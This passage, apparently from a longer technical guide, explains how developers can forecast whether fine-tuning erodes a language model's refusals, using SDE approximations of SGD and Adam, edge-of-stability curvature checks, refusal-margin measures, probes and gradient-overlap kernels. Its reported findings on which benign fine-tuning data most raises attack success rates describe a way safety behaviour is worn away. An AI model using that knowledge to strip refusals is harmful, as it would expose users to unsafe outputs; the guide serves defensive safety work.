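It then takes a step with learning rate η/l. With l = 1, the second batch drops out and SVAG is ordinary SGD. With l = 4, the two coefficients are about 1.82 and −0.82. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but their squares add up to 4, so the noise covariance is four times as large. Four such steps have the same drift as one SGD step and the same total variance, since 4 × (η/4)² × 4Σ = η²Σ. The noise is now added in smaller, more frequent increments, as in the SDE.

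Li, Malladi and Arora proved that SVAG approaches the SDE as l grows, with an error of order 1/l over a fixed length of time. The learning rate η in the SDE stays at its real value, whereas earlier theorems need it to shrink. A developer can run the check by training with l = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and plotting the refusal rate against the step number divided by l. If the curves for larger l agree with one another but not with the curve for l = 1, this suggests that the SDE doesn't describe the run.

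For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, SVAG closely followed SGD at a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8. At a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's. The N/G test had predicted that the scaling rule would fail at this larger batch size.

Malladi and colleagues adapted SVAG to Adam. Their version multiplies the noise covariance by l², divides the learning rate by l, and takes l² steps for each original one. On CIFAR-10, runs with l up to 8 stayed close to ordinary Adam in accuracy, gradient length and total noise variance. They report that the SDE also tracked Adam in common language-model settings. Replacing one Adam step takes 128 minibatch gradients at l = 8 but only eight at l = 2, which is practical for a short fine-tuning run.

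Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object that SVAG never uses the SDE's drift or diffusion terms. They argue that agreement between two algorithms with the same SDE does not show that the SDE is a good model of either. The convergence theorem addresses part of this objection by showing that SVAG approximates the SDE when l is large. But it does not establish whether l = 8 is large enough, and runs with l = 1 and l = 2 might agree only because neither is close to the SDE. A developer should therefore count the results as a pass only once they have stopped changing as l rises. On a very small model, a developer can also solve the SDE directly.

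### Compare the curvature with the learning rate

In the two-weight valley, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so a developer might expect sharpness to stay well below that threshold in a healthy run.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening. In the regime that follows, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling over the long run.

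In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) show the cycle in an image model trained with η = 0.01, which sets the threshold at 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down.

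The swings themselves bring the sharpness down. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the centre of the valley, alternating between its two sides. Averaged over both sides, the gradient is about ∇L + ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness and ∇S points in the direction in which it rises fastest. Moving against this gradient lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues average out the swings to get an equation for the centre, which they call the central flow. With one sharp direction, and with a step lasting η units of time as before, it is

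dw = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S) dt,

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. At the edge the sharpness stays constant, which fixes σ² at −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|². If following the loss gradient alone would raise the sharpness by 3 per unit of time, and |∇S|² is 600, then σ² is 0.01 and the weights swing about 0.1 to either side.

The extra term matters for persistence because it pushes the weights in a way that neither the gradient of the new loss nor the noise includes, and it does so even without randomness. When every batch contains the full dataset, the standard SDE reduces to gradient flow, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out cannot be accurate at the edge of stability. The second-order equation adds a drift correction that penalises the squared gradient, but they found that this penalty improves slightly on gradient flow before the edge and fails once training reaches it.

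Later flows describe the edge in more detail. Central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, while Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) has a separate equation for the size of the swings and so reproduces the overshoot when training first reaches the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flow to momentum, Adam and AdamW. These flows all describe training without gradient noise, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues left a minibatch version as an open problem.

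Minibatches also change what a developer has to measure. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

E[ĝᵀH_B ĝ] / E|ĝ|²,

where H_B is the Hessian of one batch's loss and ĝ is the same batch's gradient. This is the curvature that each batch's own loss has along the step SGD is about to take, averaged with more weight on large gradients. In their image classifiers, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. The ordinary sharpness settled lower, and smaller batches made it lower still. A full-batch sharpness below 2/η therefore does not clear a minibatch run.

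The perturbation test, which doesn't require computing the Hessian, raises the learning rate or cuts the batch size partway through a run. At the edge, this made the loss spike and the weights jump to another region before settling again. Before the run reached the edge, the same change only increased the usual fluctuations from gradient noise.

Andreyev and Beneventano also added artificial Gaussian noise to full-batch training. Noise that was equal in all directions, or that copied only the diagonal of SGD's covariance, did not keep the sharpness below 2/η the way minibatches do. They conclude that standard SDEs cannot describe where SGD ends up, because these equations typically leave out how the Hessian varies between batches. This criticism is fair for SDEs with constant noise but weaker when Σ depends on the weights, because when batches differ in curvature, their gradients also differ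 more as the weights move away from the minimum.

The thresholds differ for other optimisers. For full-batch gradient descent with ordinary momentum, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* gives the limit as 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9, and with minibatches the same 2026 paper finds that the behaviour depends on the batch size. For Adam the relevant curvature is that of the loss after rescaling each weight by Adam's denominator. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive a threshold of

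(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

for this quantity, where γ is the strength of weight decay. At β₁ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.00001, that is about 3.8 million, and typical weight decay makes no visible difference.

Computing Hessian eigenvalues is impractical for a large language model, so Kalra and colleagues use a substitute. They take the update the optimiser is about to make and find the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss. They double or halve the learning rate until the loss crosses its current value, then bisect, which takes five or six forward passes in total. If this critical learning rate is close to the one in use, the run is near the edge of stability. Hessian eigenvalues alone can also be misleading. In a small transformer, Farid found several eigenvalues 5% to 14% above 2/η, yet training did not diverge, and the curvature along the actual step was equal to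 2/η.

### Measure the error from finite steps

Even a run that stays clear of the edge takes steps of finite size, and this changes how far noise spreads the weights. The one-weight model of Ignashin and colleagues isolates the effect. Each batch has the loss Aθ + ½Hθ², where the curvature H has mean λ and variance Γ, as before, and the slope A has mean 0 and variance d. One SGD step turns θ into (1 − ηH)θ − ηA. If θ averages zero and has variance v, its variance after the step is

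[(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ]v + η²d.

The variance settles only if the factor in square brackets is below 1, which gives the limit ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ). Its long-run value is then ηd/[λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ]. In the standard SDE, the variance changes at the rate −(2λ − ηΓ)v + ηd, which gives the looser limit ηΓ < 2λ and a long-run variance of ηd/(2λ − ηΓ).

With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.2, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, so the variance under SGD grows by at least 5% per step, or more than a hundredfold in 100 steps. The SDE instead predicts that the variance settles at 0.5d/(2 − 1.6) = 1.25d.

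The discrepancy comes from the square of the average gradient, which contributes to the variance at the same order in η as the noise does. Ignashin and colleagues put it back into the equation:

dX = −∇L dt + √(η(D + (∇L)²)) dW,

where D is the variance of the gradient noise. In the one-weight model, this corrected equation gives exactly the same condition and long-run variance as SGD. The second-order equation of Li, Tai and E corrects the drift instead, and working through the same example shows that it makes the long-run variance less accurate. This does not contradict their theorem, which allows an error of order η².

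| Long-run variance, in units of d, with λ = 1 | η = 0.01, Γ = 3.2 | η = 0.5, Γ = 0 | η = 0.5, Γ = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.00511 | 0.33 | grows without limit |
| Standard SDE | 0.00508 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.00506 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Corrected SDE of Ignashin and colleagues | 0.00511 | 0.33 | grows without limit |

The corrected equation represents part of the average motion as random, so it scatters the weights even when D is zero and SGD would follow a single path. It is better for estimating the long-run spread near a minimum than for estimating the push from new data.

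The variance can also grow without most runs blowing up. If H is Gaussian in the example with Γ = 3.2, a typical step, leaving out the slope noise A, shrinks θ by nearly half, and the variance grows because of a few runs that draw unlucky batches. Li, Tai and E describe a similar variance-induced divergence in the SDE itself. A developer who trains ten copies could easily miss the divergence, so it helps to look at the most extreme run as well as the standard deviation.

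A developer can measure ηλ along the sharpest directions. When the curvature is the same in every batch, the SDE understates the long-run variance by a fraction ηλ/2, which is 5% at ηλ = 0.1 and 25% at ηλ = 0.5. To measure the variation Γ, the developer can compute two gradients of the same batch, at points slightly to either side of the current weights along the chosen direction. These give that batch's curvature in that direction, and repeating this for many batches gives the variance of the curvature.

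Ignashin and colleagues tested the full prediction on a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 SGD runs from one point near a minimum, drawing batches independently, and measured the variance along the 20 sharpest directions. They fitted one constant at a learning rate of 0.001 and used it to predict the variance at 0.005 and 0.01. Their discrete formula predicted it well, while the standard SDE's predictions fell further short as the learning rate rose. The variance levels off in these directions, so the test provides little evidence about the slow spreading along flat ones.

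### Examine the gradient noise

The SDE describes the noise by its covariance alone, which works if the noise from many batches adds up to something close to Gaussian. In 2019 Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, and modelled it with a family of distributions whose tail index α is at most 2. The Gaussian has α = 2, and every smaller value gives infinite variance.

If the noise were heavy-tailed, the sum of k independent draws would grow as k^(1/α) instead of √k. Over 10,000 steps, noise with α = 2 moves a weight about 100 times as far as it does in one step, while noise with α = 1.5 moves it about 460 times as far. Most of the movement in the heavy-tailed case would come from a few large jumps. A forecast of slow erosion based on Σ would then miss the main danger, which is that a single jump could remove a behaviour.

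Researchers disagree about whether measured gradient noise is close to Gaussian or has long tails, and Malladi and colleagues regard the question as open. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the method behind the 2019 result can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed for single numbers, not vectors. Later experiments with images, text and tabular data again found long tails, with different tail indices for different parameters, but *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* reports finite variance and noise close to Gaussian.

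Gradient noise cannot have infinite variance at a fixed point in weight space, because a finite dataset offers only finitely many batches. But a forecast still requires the run to include enough batches for their sum to look Gaussian in the direction that affects the behaviour. A developer can test this by projecting several hundred minibatch gradients onto the gradient of the refusal probability, which gives one number per batch instead of a vector. If these numbers are Gaussian, then after subtracting their mean, the most extreme 1% should contribute about 8% of the sum of squares. If 1% of the batches contribute half of it, the covariance is a poor summary of the noise, and the examples in those batches are worth inspecting.

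The shape of the noise hardly matters for some purposes. Li, Malladi and Arora trained an image classifier with ordinary SGD and again with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy was 89.4% with SGD and 89.3% with Gaussian noise, but only 75.5% with full-batch training without noise. This supports using an SDE to predict average accuracy. It is weaker evidence that an SDE can predict the chance of a model losing its refusal behaviour, because that may depend on rare batches.

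The equation also assumes independent batches, as does the analysis by Ignashin and colleagues. Sampling without replacement breaks this assumption. At a constant learning rate, the noise in a flat direction then largely cancels by the end of each epoch. A decaying learning rate prevents full cancellation because early batches count for more than late ones. If the rate falls linearly to zero over a single epoch, the final spread is half what independent batches would produce.

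Because of this cancellation, a developer who repeatedly trains on one known dataset should expect less spread than the standard equation predicts. A downstream user's dataset, however, may be a random sample from a larger source. If training passes over it once, the batches are independent draws from that source, and the standard equation applies with L as the average loss over the source. The predicted spread then includes differences between the datasets that could have been drawn.

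The developer can easily check whether the equation describes the run by training some copies with shuffling and others with independent batches, then comparing how much refusal rates vary within each group. A clear difference means the standard equation does not describe the shuffled runs.

### Compare the run's length with the guarantee

The error bound holds only for a fixed length of time T. With a learning rate of 0.01, 200 steps last 2 units of time and 10,000 steps last 100. In a direction where the loss curves downwards with a curvature of −0.1, a small early error grows by a factor of e^(0.1T), which is about 1.2 after 2 units and 22,000 after 100.

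If the loss curves upward in every direction, with curvature at least λ, each step multiplies earlier errors by about 1 − ηλ. If each step also adds an error of at most cη², for some constant c, the total never exceeds cη/λ, a bound that is uniform in time because it holds however long the run. The bound is of limited use for fine-tuning because it grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and a large language model's loss is nearly flat in many directions.

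If the noise along a flat direction is constant and independent, the SDE gives the correct variance after any number of steps. The forecast becomes inaccurate when the equation omits small effects that always push the same way. Suppose it omits a drift of 0.5η. With η = 0.01, this moves a weight by 0.005 after one unit of time (100 steps), but by 0.5 after 100 units (10,000 steps). Erosion from noise also takes about 1/η² steps, or 10,000 here, so a test of the first few hundred steps cannot validate a forecast of it.

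With Adam, T can be misleadingly small. For 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, it is a millionth of a unit, but the rates in Adam's equation are correspondingly large. At β₁ = 0.9, the influence of past gradients on the average gradient m decays over about ten steps, so the run lasts about 1,000 times as long as this decay. The number of times a process can relax or grow during the run is a better guide to accumulated error than T.

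A developer should continue the batch-size and SVAG comparisons to the end of the planned run and plot the gap in refusal rates over time. The gap is tolerable if it levels off at a small enough value, but if it keeps growing, the developer can't extrapolate to longer runs.

### What this means for fine-tuning language models

Much of the evidence for these checks comes from image classifiers, and the experiments on language models measured loss, curvature or the spread of weights, not refusals. Fine-tuning has one clear advantage because its learning rates are usually small. A small η reduces the finite-step error by keeping ηλ low, and it also raises the threshold 2/η.

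The curvature at the start may reduce this advantage. Kalra and colleagues measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model with 7 billion parameters. After an early drop, the sharpness rose throughout pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion, while the learning rate was falling. A model released at the end of such a schedule is adapted to a very low learning rate. If a user then starts fine-tuning at a higher rate, the threshold may drop below the model's existing sharpness, and the first steps could push the weights out of their current region. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening happens only when the starting sharpness is below the level at which training would stabilise it. A user's run could begin above that level and never show the gradual rise in sharpness that would otherwise serve as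 a warning.

The same measurement can show how much a step on new data could damage an old ability. Kalra and colleagues take the update computed from the new data and find the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss on the old data. They tested this by training OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and pretraining text. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were best preserved below this learning rate, while scores on school mathematics usually improved most above it. A developer could replace the loss on the old data with the loss on a set of refusals. This checks the average gradient, because it considers a single update and has no noise term.

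Adam is a harder case. Its SDE requires gradient noise to be much larger than the average gradient, and the approximation theorem does not cover the start of the run, when Adam's running averages are still forming. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that language models forgot quickly at the beginning of fine-tuning and then remained stable. The equation may therefore be least reliable when most of the forgetting happens. Su and Zhang's trouble with Adam after about ten steps also suggests this.

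A developer who can run the early steps does not need the equation for them. A safer method is to train several copies through the initial drop, measure G and N along the way, and start the SDE from the resulting spread of weights once N is well above G. For a downstream user's run, the developer can do this only on stand-in datasets.

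## Turning a behaviour into a quantity the equation can follow

The SDE describes how billions of weights move, but the developer wants to know whether the model will still refuse. A behavioural measure b(θ) connects the two by turning any setting of the weights into one number. The first-order theorem of Li and colleagues covers test functions with two continuous derivatives, so b has to change smoothly with the weights. The measure should also start to fall before the behaviour disappears, and a fall should mean that the behaviour has become weaker.

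### Choosing a measure

A judged rate is closest to what the developer cares about. Cao and colleagues gave each model 288 harmful requests and had another language model label every answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Their models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. As the weights move, a rate computed this way stays constant until an answer changes label, then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Sampling answers from the model's probabilities removes the jumps. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines an alignment score of this kind, the average probability that a sampled answer counts as aligned.

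Even a smooth rate can hide slow damage. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and let the margin m be the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. The probability of refusing is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

and it changes with m at the rate p(1 − p). A margin of 6 gives a refusal probability of 99.8%, a margin of 4 gives 98.2%, a margin of 2 gives 88.1%, and a margin of 0 gives 50%. Losing the first third of the margin therefore costs 1.6 percentage points, while losing the last third costs 38. With one sampled answer to each of 288 requests, chance alone shifts a rate of 98% by nearly a point, so the developer could easily miss the first loss. With greedy decoding the rate wouldn't move until the margin reached zero.

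Huang and colleagues derive the same factor p(1 − p) at each point in a longer answer. They also trained models towards a behaviour, trained it away until the score was back near its starting value, and then trained towards it again. Models given more initial training relearned the behaviour faster despite restarting from similar scores, so models that show a behaviour at the same rate can still have different weights.

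The margin doesn't flatten out in this way. For factual questions with four candidate answers, Su and Zhang subtract the log-probability of the most probable wrong answer from that of the right one, so the margin is positive exactly when the model answers correctly. This margin has a kink wherever two wrong answers tie for most probable, but subtracting the log of the wrong answers' combined probability instead removes the kink. For free text, which has no fixed list of alternative answers, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each prompt with one refusal and one helpful answer and takes the difference between their log-probabilities.

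Comparing an answer with only one rival is risky, because a third answer may overtake both. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied preference training, which widens the gap between a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

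Tracking the log-probability of the desired reply would catch this failure, but it can also raise false alarms, since a model can refuse in other words. After training on ordinary instructions, one of Cao and colleagues' models still declined to explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but it gave a warning instead of its stock refusal. A measure that pools many refusals is more robust. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) uses the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, which harmful fine-tuning cut from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. The log-odds of this probability, log(p/(1 − p)), give a margin over all other openings combined. This margin is probably the best choice of b for refusals, as long as the developer also checks it against judged answers, because it miscounts answers that open with a refusal and then comply, or that start to comply and then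 decline.

Divergence from the original model is easy to compute and needs no judge. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. On a small image task, the same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The relationship looks weaker in larger tests on language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found some negative correlations, though from only six data points each. Divergence also doesn't measure the direction of a change, so a model counts as changed whether it now refuses more firmly or has stopped refusing.

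A probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activity. In all of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, probes still distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer, the same probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation in models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in the others.

The probe's reading just before the answer can give an early warning that refusals are weakening. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation had fallen by half after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. But the separation also fell, to about 84%, in runs that kept their refusals, where the median rise in compliance stayed at zero. The original model's probe scores also poorly predicted which requests would later get through (an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5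 is chance), so a request's distance from the probe's threshold is a poor substitute for a margin. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Itô's formula

Given a smooth b, the next step is to find how it changes as the weights follow the SDE. The ordinary chain rule would give ∇b·dX, but this leaves something out. The random part of dX is of order √dt, so its square is of order dt, the same as the drift. The expansion therefore needs a second-order term:

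db = ∇b·dX + ½ dXᵀ∇²b dX,

where ∇²b is the matrix of second derivatives of b. The random part of dX has covariance ηΣ dt, so the second-order term contributes (η/2) tr(Σ∇²b) dt, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting the SDE for dX gives Itô's formula for a behaviour:

db = −∇b·∇L dt + (η/2) tr(Σ∇²b) dt + √η ∇b·Σ^(1/2) dW.

*Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the general version, in which the noise can depend on the weights. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) applied the formula to the training loss. In that case, the first term always lowers the loss, and the second raises it where the loss curves upwards.

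The first term, −∇b·∇L, is the push. It is negative when the changes that reduce the new loss also weaken the behaviour. It doesn't contain Σ, so gradient flow predicts it equally well.

The second term is a noise-induced shift, which appears when b is curved. If b is at a peak, a random movement in any direction lowers it, so the decreases accumulate even though the noise averages to zero. Divergence from the original model starts at its minimum of zero, so noise raises it. Its gradient is zero at that point, so at first the shift is the only nonzero term. For the flat direction y, the shift adds up to the slow damage estimated earlier as ½FηTs².

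The shift also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose noise leaves the average margin at 4 but puts half the runs at 2 and half at 6. The average refusal probability still falls from 98.2% to 93.9%. A developer should therefore apply the formula to one measure throughout and convert the whole distribution of margins into a rate at the end.

Modelling the shift, like modelling that slow damage, requires the second-order SDE. Its corrected drift adds another term of the same order, −(η/2)∇b·H∇L, where H is the Hessian of the loss.

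The model's current outputs aren't enough to calculate the shift. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) tries to write an equation for the outputs alone and finds that the Itô correction prevents it. Two settings of the weights can have the same output errors and the same overlaps between output gradients, yet respond differently to noise.

The third term, √η ∇b·Σ^(1/2) dW, is the random fluctuation. It averages to zero over many runs but not within one run, and only noise along ∇b contributes to it. When Su and Zhang perturbed weights along random directions, the margins changed by less than the computation's numerical noise.

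The developer can estimate all three terms from minibatch gradients. Across batches, the mean of each gradient's dot product with ∇b gives the push with its sign reversed, and the standard deviation gives the size of the fluctuation. To estimate the shift, the developer can move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along one batch's gradient noise ξ and compare b at those two points with b at the original weights. This gives the curvature ξᵀ∇²bξ, whose average over batches is tr(Σ∇²b). Under Adam, the push depends on Adam's actual average update, so ∇b·∇L can be misleading.

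### Push against noise in the linear case

The simplest forecast treats b as a linear function of the weights and assumes that the average gradient and the noise stay constant. The shift is then zero. Let g now be the overlap ∇b·∇L, where a positive value means damage, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise along ∇b, so σ² = ∇bᵀΣ∇b. As with a single weight, n steps lower b by ηgn on average and add a random change of about ησ√n.

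If b is a margin that starts at m, the push alone removes it after

m/(ηg) steps,

and the noise alone reaches a typical size of m after

(m/(ησ))² steps.

The two times are equal when m = ησ²/g. Noise acts first on smaller margins, and the push acts first on larger ones.

If η = 0.001, g = 0.02, σ = 1 and the margin m is 0.1, the push alone would take 0.1/(0.001 × 0.02) = 5,000 steps to use up the margin, and the noise alone would take (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000. At a margin of 0.05, each would take 2,500 steps.

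Individual runs can reach a margin of zero well before or after these times. With noise alone, about 32% of runs would reach it by step 10,000. With both effects together, the margin first reaches zero after 5,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. About 23% of runs get there within 2,500 steps, and 8% or 9% still haven't after 10,000. Gradient flow instead predicts that every run loses the behaviour at step 5,000.

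Lowering the learning rate favours the push:

| Learning rate | Steps for the push | Steps for the noise | Margin at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 |

The push overtakes the noise after (σ/g)² = 2,500 steps at any learning rate. At a lower rate, b has moved less by then, so the push has more of the margin left to remove. A larger batch has a similar effect because it reduces σ². Quadrupling the batch size at η = 0.001 lowers the tie point between push and noise to 0.0125.

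A margin of 0.1 is very small, equivalent to a refusal probability of 52.5% against a single rival. A model that refuses 99.3% of the time has a margin of 5, which the push would remove in 250,000 steps and the noise in 25 million. Noise would act first on that margin only if g were below 0.0002. In this simple model, noise mainly matters for behaviours that are already close to failing, or in very long runs with almost no push.

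The straight-line forecast leaves out the curvature of the new loss, which can greatly change the answer. Suppose b changes at unit rate along a single direction in which the new loss has a curvature of 1. The average gradient shrinks as the weights approach the new minimum, so b stops falling on average once it has dropped by 0.02. The random spread levels off at √(ησ²/2), or about 0.022. A margin of 0.1 would then usually last far longer than 10,000 steps.

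It also assumes that the gradients don't change during the run. Su and Zhang measured how small weight changes affected the margins of individual facts, and their first-order model's predictions for new small changes correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on that model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the model. A developer should therefore remeasure g and σ at several points in a run, and stop relying on the straight-line forecast if these values change substantially before the margin runs out.

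## Estimating the push from new training data

The simplest forecast without noise holds the overlap ∇b·∇L constant at its value at the start of the run. This needs only two gradients, one of the behavioural measure b over a set of harmful requests and one of the loss L over the new data.

### First-order overlap and the kernel

The average gradient is a mean over training examples, so each example contributes its own share of the push. Let f(x) be one output of the model for the input x, such as a logit, the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. An SGD step on a training example xᵢ moves the weights by −ηχᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where χᵢ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to f(xᵢ). The output for another input x then changes by about

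Δf(x) = −η χᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that changes the output for one input also changes the output for another.

Suppose f is the logit of "Sure" as the first word of an answer. The answer in a harmless training example begins with "Sure", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, so χ is −0.4. If η is 0.001 and the kernel between this example and a harmful request is 50, one step raises the request's logit for "Sure" by 0.02. If the example's kernel with itself is 100, the same step raises its own logit by 0.04. The request's logit rises half as much as the example's at any learning rate, so a rise of 4 in the example's logit comes with a rise of 2 in the request's. That would cut a refusal margin from 5 to 3 and the refusal probability from 99.3% to 95.3%. The push fades as the model learns the example,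 because χ shrinks to −0.1 when the probability of "Sure" reaches 0.9.

A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel between two inputs is a matrix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a one-step formula by Ren and Sutherland for this case:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the model's probabilities on the training example minus the target, and K determines how this error changes the logits for the other input x′. A converts these logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their probability-weighted average, using the model's current probabilities. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of an answer, which keeps the computation manageable and suits refusals, since the opening words often determine whether a model refuses.

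In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set two further conditions for forecasting a whole run from the starting kernel: the outputs must respond linearly to each change in the weights, and the gradients ∇f must stay close to their starting values. They prove that both hold in very wide models if pretraining has already nearly taught the model the new task. The errors χ are then small, so the weights barely have to move.

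They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using 14 classification tasks phrased as fill-in-the-blank questions, with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions, but the thresholds were lenient. The linear model had to deliver only half of the improvement from real fine-tuning, so a task could pass even if a first-order forecast missed half of the change. The kernel's average relative change only had to be below 2, so every entry could have doubled.

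The same paper derives a kernel for the early steps of Adam, which it approximates by the sign of the gradient:

Δf(x) ≈ −η sign(χᵢ) ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(xᵢ)).

Because only the sign of χ appears, an example the model has nearly learned pushes as hard as one it gets badly wrong, so the fading in the "Sure" example would not happen.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the linear forecast for noise-free training with a squared loss and a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting point. The bound on how far the weights move levels off with the penalty but grows in proportion to time without it. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the bound on the gap between the real and linearised outputs grows as the square of training time. Someone adapting a released model usually has no reason to add such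 a penalty, so the linear forecast should be trusted only for a short time.

### Does low overlap protect refusals?

The starting overlap does not fully determine the outcome, so a developer may not be able to protect refusals by choosing data with little overlap. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They ranked examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the gradient of openly harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, rose from 6.2% to 52.7%. With 100 random examples, it rose to 76.2%.

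Two versions of the model with extra safety training started at 0%. Both ended at about 54% after training on the low-ranked examples, against 83.0% and 63.4% after training on random ones. A second ranking method worked less well, and for one version its low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). So the starting overlap is somewhat informative, but low overlap doesn't keep refusals intact. The ranking used the gradient of harmful training data, which is only a proxy for the gradient of a refusal margin. The overlap may also have changed during training, though the run lasted only 25 steps.

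The push depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction, and a cosine measures only direction. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked the examples in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, by gradient length alone. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples at a time. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the longest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with examples near the median. The long gradients came mostly from tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the chat model would have written something longer. An example can therefore push hard on refusals because of its format, even if its content has nothing to do with safety.

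### Curvature that bends the path

The bending that Springer and colleagues describe requires three conditions: the behaviour is sensitive in only a few directions, the new data's gradient initially has almost no component along those directions, and the curvature of the new loss turns the gradient towards them as the weights move. A first-order forecast would predict no damage here.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Take the loss

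L = gx + cxy,

where x is a harmless direction, y is a sensitive one, g is the slope along x at the start, and c is the coupling between the two. The gradient is (g + cy, cx). At x = y = 0 it has no component along y, so training first moves only x:

x ≈ −gt.

The gradient along y is now cx ≈ −cgt. Gradient flow moves against it, so y grows at the rate cgt, and

y ≈ cgt²/2.

If the Fisher matrix has the entry λ for y and zeros elsewhere, the damage is

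½λy² ≈ λc²g²t⁴/8.

With g = c = 0.1, λ = 4 and a learning rate of 0.01, the damage is about 0.03 after 500 steps and 0.5 after 1,000, since doubling the time multiplies it by 16. The formula holds only early in the run, because the exact solution, y = (g/c)(cosh(ct) − 1), grows exponentially once ct is well above 1.

A small initial overlap easily hides this effect. If the gradient also pushes y upwards at a rate a from the start, it adds a·t to y, which is more than curvature adds until t = 2a/(cg). With a = 0.01, a tenth of the slope along x, the two contributions are equal after 200 steps. Until then, the damage grows roughly as t².

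The exponent also depends on how the change in behaviour is measured. Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model starts at its minimum, so it grows with the square of the displacement. If the displacement grows as t², the divergence grows as t⁴. A refusal margin that changes linearly with y would fall only as t².

All of these formulas depend on the learning rate η and the number of steps k only through their product, t = ηk. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given amount of damage, just as it does for a constant push.

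### The experiments do not test the exponent

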